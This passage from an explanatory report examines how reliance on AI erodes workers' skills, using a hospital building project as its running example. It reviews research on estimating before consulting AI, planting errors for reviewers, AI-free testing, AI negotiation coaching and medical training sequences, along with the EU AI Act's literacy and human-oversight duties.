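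Wages can correct part of this. An assistant who expects to earn more later might accept £15,000 less during training, which would reduce the contractor's cost to £15,000. Training would then be profitable even if the assistant left after two years. A contract could instead require assistants to repay some of the cost if they leave early. For managers, Caosun and Aral suggest bonuses that depend on how their staff's skills develop in later years, modelled on share awards that executives receive only after a delay or may have to return.

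These remedies have limits. Some assistants cannot afford lower pay, and few can tell in advance whether the training will be any good. A repayment clause may keep someone in a bad job. A bonus for preserving skill requires a way to measure that skill, which few firms have.

When it is harder for workers to leave, the firm keeps more of the benefit of training them, but they have less reason to protect their own skills. Caosun and Aral give the example of a software engineer, who will resist work that erodes a marketable skill in a city full of employers but has less to lose in a company town.

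None of this shows how much firms underinvest because of AI. Caosun and Aral propose testing this directly by randomly giving some managers short-term bonuses and others multi-year targets, then comparing the managers' use of AI and their staff's skills.

### What jobs require and what people can do

In *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) examine how job requirements changed in the United States between 2011 and 2025. They use O*NET, a government-sponsored database that describes occupations partly through surveys of workers. For each occupation, it rates the importance and required level of around 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge. They multiply the two ratings and compare the results at the start and end of the period.

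They measure exposure to AI in two ways. One matches descriptions of 383 AI benchmarks to descriptions of human capabilities, then uses the models' scores on those benchmarks. The other counts AI-related publications about each capability.

Within occupations, required proficiency rose more for the capabilities most exposed to AI. But total requirements fell in occupations with more exposure overall. Both can happen if requirements for the less exposed capabilities fall far enough. For example, if a job's rating for reasoning rises from 50 to 55 while its ratings for memory and manual precision each fall from 40 to 30, its total falls from 130 to 115.

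The study can't show that AI caused these changes. Its benchmark scores cover only 2023 to 2025, while the job requirements go back to 2011, and much of the change may therefore have come before modern language models. The two measures of exposure are also only weakly correlated for individual capabilities (0.24). The benchmark measure ranks deductive reasoning as the most exposed capability, whereas the publication measure ranks physical stamina first, which may reflect research on robots.

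Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026), in *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, find a similar narrowing in European job advertisements. The number of advertisements in occupations exposed to AI rose, but their requirements became more concentrated on a core of technical skills. This is some evidence against the idea that employers will respond to AI by asking for more skill with people.

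Neither study measures what workers can do. If software takes over a scheduler's calculations, the job immediately requires less arithmetic, but an experienced scheduler can still do it. Conversely, the airline pilots in the simulator struggled to keep track of their position, although their job still required it.

When a job requires less of a skill, workers' ability may well decline over time, because they practise less and employers stop selecting for it. If the job no longer needs the skill even when the software fails, losing it may do very little harm. The hospital should worry more about a skill that is no longer in the job description but that staff still need when the schedule is wrong.

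## Training and work design that preserve skills

Hospital staff can keep a skill that is no longer in their job description by practising it separately or by using it in ordinary work, for example by estimating a delay before they look at the AI's figure. Most experiments on these methods test whether people make a better decision that day, and very few test whether they can still do the work a year later.

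### Estimating before the AI does

People who write down their own estimate before seeing the AI's have to work out what the job involves, and the AI's answer can't influence their figure. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) applies this argument to doctors treating chest pain. In a study of 42.6 million US emergency visits for chest pain, only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors therefore have to consider several explanations, and trainees who always get the first list from an AI do not practise making one. Guidance described by the AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, similarly tells students to use their brain first and check AI second, but both sources are expert opinion.

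Trials give less support to the idea that estimating first improves the decision itself. Clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial scored no higher when they answered before the AI did, and dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study abandoned some correct answers even though they had all answered first.

The better reasons for making an estimate before consulting the AI are that it gives people practice and leaves a record of whether they or the AI were right. In the share-price experiment by Tse and colleagues, people gave a poor algorithm much less weight once they knew how accurate their own forecasts had been. People should leave their estimate out of the prompt, because the AI may otherwise repeat it.

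If each estimate takes ten minutes, estimates for all 200 of the director's yearly recommendations would take about 33 hours, while estimates for only the 20 most expensive would take just over three.

### Making people think before they accept

Software can also make people slow down before they rely on an AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people make decisions about nutrition with an AI. One version of the software made people request the AI's suggestion, another made them decide before seeing it, and a third made them wait for it. These versions reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the staff who most need such a design may benefit least from it.

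A more selective design, such as the traffic-light signals that helped doctors in the 2026 trial, might annoy people less. The compulsory risk session in the hybrid sprint-planning team was also selective, but in that it made people think about one part of the plan. None of these experiments measured whether people kept their skills.

Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 professional writers. Those who saw AI as a rival reported more effort to maintain their skills, while those who saw it as a collaborator reported more productivity and satisfaction. Writers who strongly held both views reported high productivity and skill maintenance, but less satisfaction than those who saw AI only as a collaborator. The researchers suggest adding some friction to AI tools. The survey did not test anyone's writing,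 and writers who already work hard at their craft may be more likely to see AI as a rival.

### Planting errors

If reviewers stop looking for mistakes because they seldom find any, an organisation can add some on purpose and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Airports do something similar with security staff, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

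Planted errors also measure how well the review works. Suppose the hospital plants 20 errors in its drawings, and reviewers catch 12 of them (60%) and three real errors. If the real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were probably about five, so about two remain. This is a rough estimate, because with 20 planted errors the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%.

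The case for planting errors in project reviews rests on this reasoning and on practice in other fields, not on trials. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters read applications more carefully when their AI was deliberately imperfect, which supports the idea that errors keep people alert. But reviewers who expect errors may also change more correct answers. Someone also has to write believable mistakes, keep a list of them and remove every one before a builder sees the drawing.

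Trainers can plant mistakes more safely in an exercise than in real work. *From authoring to editing* proposes such an exercise for medical trainees, who would look for mistakes in an AI-written note after a simulated appointment. The framework is preliminary and has not been tested.

### Working, rehearsing and taking tests without AI

Regular unaided work should slow skill decay, but the evidence from colonoscopy studies is mixed. Doctors at the Japanese hospital and the Polish centres all alternated between working with and without AI, but unaided detection fell only at the Polish centres. Neither study compared this pattern with constant AI use, so the right amount of unaided work is unknown.

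Working without AI to maintain a skill may make the work slower or worse. Nobody should examine patients without a helpful AI just to stay in practice if a simulator would do. A project team can practise on a finished project, where a poor estimate harms no one and the real outcome is known.

Simulation is most useful for rare events. Airline pilots' trouble with keeping track of their position suggests that a rehearsal should test whether people can keep track of the situation themselves. For the hospital, the director could switch off the coordination software for an afternoon, announce that the ventilation units have arrived damaged, and ask the team to work out a new order of work. The director would assess the team mainly on that plan and give little weight to how smoothly the meeting was chaired.

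Testing people without AI shows who needs practice. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, the research firm Gartner predicted that half of organisations worldwide would require "AI-free" skills assessments through 2026.

Short tests can give misleading results. A scheduler who finds 80% of clashes on average will find 13 or fewer out of 20 about 9% of the time by chance. With 40 clashes, the chance of finding an equally low share (26 or fewer) falls to about 2%. One low score is therefore a reason to test again before concluding that the scheduler has lost the skill.

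### Rehearsing a negotiation with an AI

*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI coach called Trucey on 267 people, nearly three-quarters of whom had at least seven years' work experience. Each prepared to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off.

Of the participants, 134 used Trucey, a tool built on GPT-4.1. They answered questions about their supervisor's personality, received advice in small steps based on negotiation theory, and then rehearsed the conversation with Trucey playing the supervisor. Another 66 used ordinary ChatGPT, and 67 read a handbook with the same theory but no AI. Everyone had the same amount of time. The table shows the average changes in participants' self-ratings and how usable they found each method.

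| | Trucey | ChatGPT | Handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negotiating | −0.19 | +0.14 | −0.10 |
| Willingness to start a negotiation | +0.26 | +0.36 | +0.31 |
| Sense of empowerment | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 74.2 | 79.0 | 80.5 |

The handbook clearly did better than Trucey on empowerment. Fear fell most in the Trucey group, but the difference from the handbook group was small and could be due to chance. Duddu and colleagues report Trucey's advantage over ChatGPT in reducing fear as significant, but their t-value of −1.8 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. Willingness to negotiate rose about equally in all three groups.

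Several of the 15 people interviewed about these methods preferred the handbook because they could skim it and see everything at once, while the AI's advice came in fragments. They did value the chance to rehearse an uncomfortable conversation. Reading first and rehearsing afterwards is an obvious combination, but the experiment did not test it.

The study measured how prepared people felt, but none of them went on to negotiate. It therefore doesn't show whether they would get a better deal, since people can feel less afraid and still concede too much.

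The closest evidence that such practice carries over comes from medicine. *Artificial intelligence based clinical exam training* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Lavigne and colleagues in which students with access to an AI training platform scored higher on a standardised clinical exam than a control group and felt more emotionally ready. In such exams, students typically move between set tasks, often with actors as patients. This is a more demanding test than a questionnaire, but students can prepare for the format, whereas a contractor may refuse to discuss the early ward and bring up last year's unpaid invoice instead.

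Weidmann, Xu and Deming compared leading people with leading AI agents, but they did not test whether practice with AI improves skills. Such practice could even teach bad habits if the AI opponent concedes too easily. A director who learns that firmness always works may be surprised by a real contractor who doesn't give in. Duddu and colleagues made their simulated supervisor resistant for a similar reason.

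A better test would randomly assign project staff to rehearse with an AI, rehearse with a colleague or read a handbook for the same amount of time. Each person would then negotiate with an actor, and assessors who did not know how that person had prepared would judge the agreement. Until someone runs such a test, AI rehearsal is better treated as a cheap supplement to sitting in on real meetings than as a replacement for it.

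### Should beginners start without AI?

A 2026 article in *Nature Medicine*, led by Duke-NUS Medical School, proposes that medical trainees first build competence without AI, then learn when to doubt it ("calibrated scepticism"), and finally use it under supervision. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation, similarly suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence.

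The reasoning is that people can't judge an AI's diagnosis if they have never learned to diagnose. But no trial has compared the sequence with another way of training doctors. According to The Next Web, the article acknowledges that there is no direct evidence from medical training, so the argument relies on learning theory and results from other fields.

Those results support only part of the sequence. AI reduced learning among the programmers and the pupils who used an ordinary chatbot, but not among the pupils who used a guided tutor, and the undergraduates learned more with it. A long ban could therefore limit beginners' learning in some cases and protect it in others. The tasks beginners are given to do with AI may matter more than when they get access to it.

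Fixed phases are also based on the assumption that a person is either a beginner or an expert at everything. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced clinician can still be a novice with an unfamiliar kind of case. Similarly, a director who has built ten schools may be a novice at building their first operating theatre.

Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, propose instead deciding task by task how to use AI. In a "Substitute" task, the AI does work that the learner lacks the knowledge to do. In a "Complement" task, it extends what a more expert learner can do. In an "Aid" task, the learner does the reasoning with support from AI. A "Non-Negotiable" task belongs with a human expert, because it needs relational or ethical judgement or because the learner would lose too much by delegating it. For the hospital's assistant, translating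 a supplier's certificate might be a Substitute task, estimating the duct work an Aid task, and calming an angry foreman a Non-Negotiable task.

This is more flexible but just as untested, and it depends on learners knowing their own limits. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. A supervisor would therefore have to make many of the choices at first.

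Either approach also has to account for trainees' existing use of AI. In a survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of graduate medical trainees used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI.

### What the hospital could do

The project could apply these measures to a few tasks over the six months before handover. The hours below are invented, but they show roughly how much time this might take.

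| Task | What people do | Time over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Handover forecast | Director and site manager each write an estimate every month before seeing the AI's | 3 hours |
| Task durations | Assistant estimates two tasks a week first, then asks the foreman about the biggest difference | 26 hours |
| Drawing review | An engineer plants two errors a month and removes them afterwards | 12 hours |
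| Damaged-units exercise | Six people replan for half a day without AI | 24 hours |

That is 65 hours, or about eight working days. It is small compared with the loss from a late handover, though nobody can say how much of that loss the plan would prevent.

Before seeing the AI's list of risks, the project team should list the risks that arise from things the files don't record, such as a promise made by telephone, two foremen who have stopped speaking to each other, or what the residents are angriest about. The AI can search the documents for expired certificates and clashing dates. The team then merges the two lists.

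The assistant should attend meetings where people bargain, admit problems or have to defend a decision, such as the contractor's progress meeting, the inspector's visit and the director's presentation to the board. Before the contractor's meeting, the assistant could write down what the contractor will probably say about the ventilation units, and afterwards spend ten minutes with the director discussing what turned out differently. An AI summary is enough for a routine status meeting.

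A project team should leave a decision entirely to the AI when checking it would cost more than it saves, unless a junior needs the practice. A three-minute check by someone paid £75 an hour costs £3.75. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases and an average error costs £100, the expected loss is only 50p per decision, so the check isn't worthwhile. If an average error costs £5,000, the expected loss is £25, and the check is worthwhile if it prevents at least 15% of that loss on average. The team could usually delegate formatting minutes and booking crane hours within an agreed limit, but not contract notices, payments or changes that affect several trades.

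### What EU law requires

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that postpones the AI Act's high-risk rules, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Commission had proposed the postponement in November 2025.

| Article | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and users of any AI system in their work must support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
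| 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign suitable people to oversee them | The same dates as Article 14 |

Article 4 of the AI Act used to require organisations to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as best they could. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Cooley describes the duty as shifting towards the Commission and member states, but the amended text still places it on organisations too.

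AI literacy in the Act means the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks, which is different from being able to find an error. *AI In Dental Education* distinguishes a general understanding of AI from the ability to check a particular output against evidence and one's own reasoning, and describes the second as the more direct protection against failing to learn or learning something wrong. A course on how chatbots work could improve the hospital's AI literacy without helping anyone notice that a schedule leaves out the inspector.

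According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand an AI system's limits, monitor it, and remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, however. Many students in the flight task followed wrong instructions despite a warning, and flawed advice misled even AI-trained doctors.

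Article 26 is more practical and requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows the same wording in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

If the hospital were in the EU, probably only Article 4 would apply to its building forecast, but the hospital could still use Article 26 as a checklist for anyone it asks to approve an AI's work.

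### Can oversight make someone take the blame?

A person who formally oversees an AI may have too little time or skill to stop its mistakes, yet still be blamed for them. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system and its makers by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

The objection is valid for many arrangements. An organisation that asks someone to approve 200 actions a day knows in advance that this person can't check them all. Article 26 seems to rule out appointing someone without the competence or authority to intervene, and the "support" it requires could reasonably include time. But it sets no minimum time per decision and doesn't require anyone to test whether the overseer catches errors.

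Removing responsibility altogether would also be a mistake, because responsibility can make people check more carefully, provided they are able to check. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people followed an automated aid's errors less often when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance.

Planted errors would help here as well. If the hospital knows that its reviewer catches only 40% of them, it cannot fairly blame the next missed error on one person's carelessness. It has to give the reviewer more time, better evidence or fewer drawings, or take responsibility for the risk.

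The reviewer who has time to check 12 of 20 drawings should therefore sign only those 12. The record for the other eight should state that only software checked them, and name the manager who decided that this was enough.
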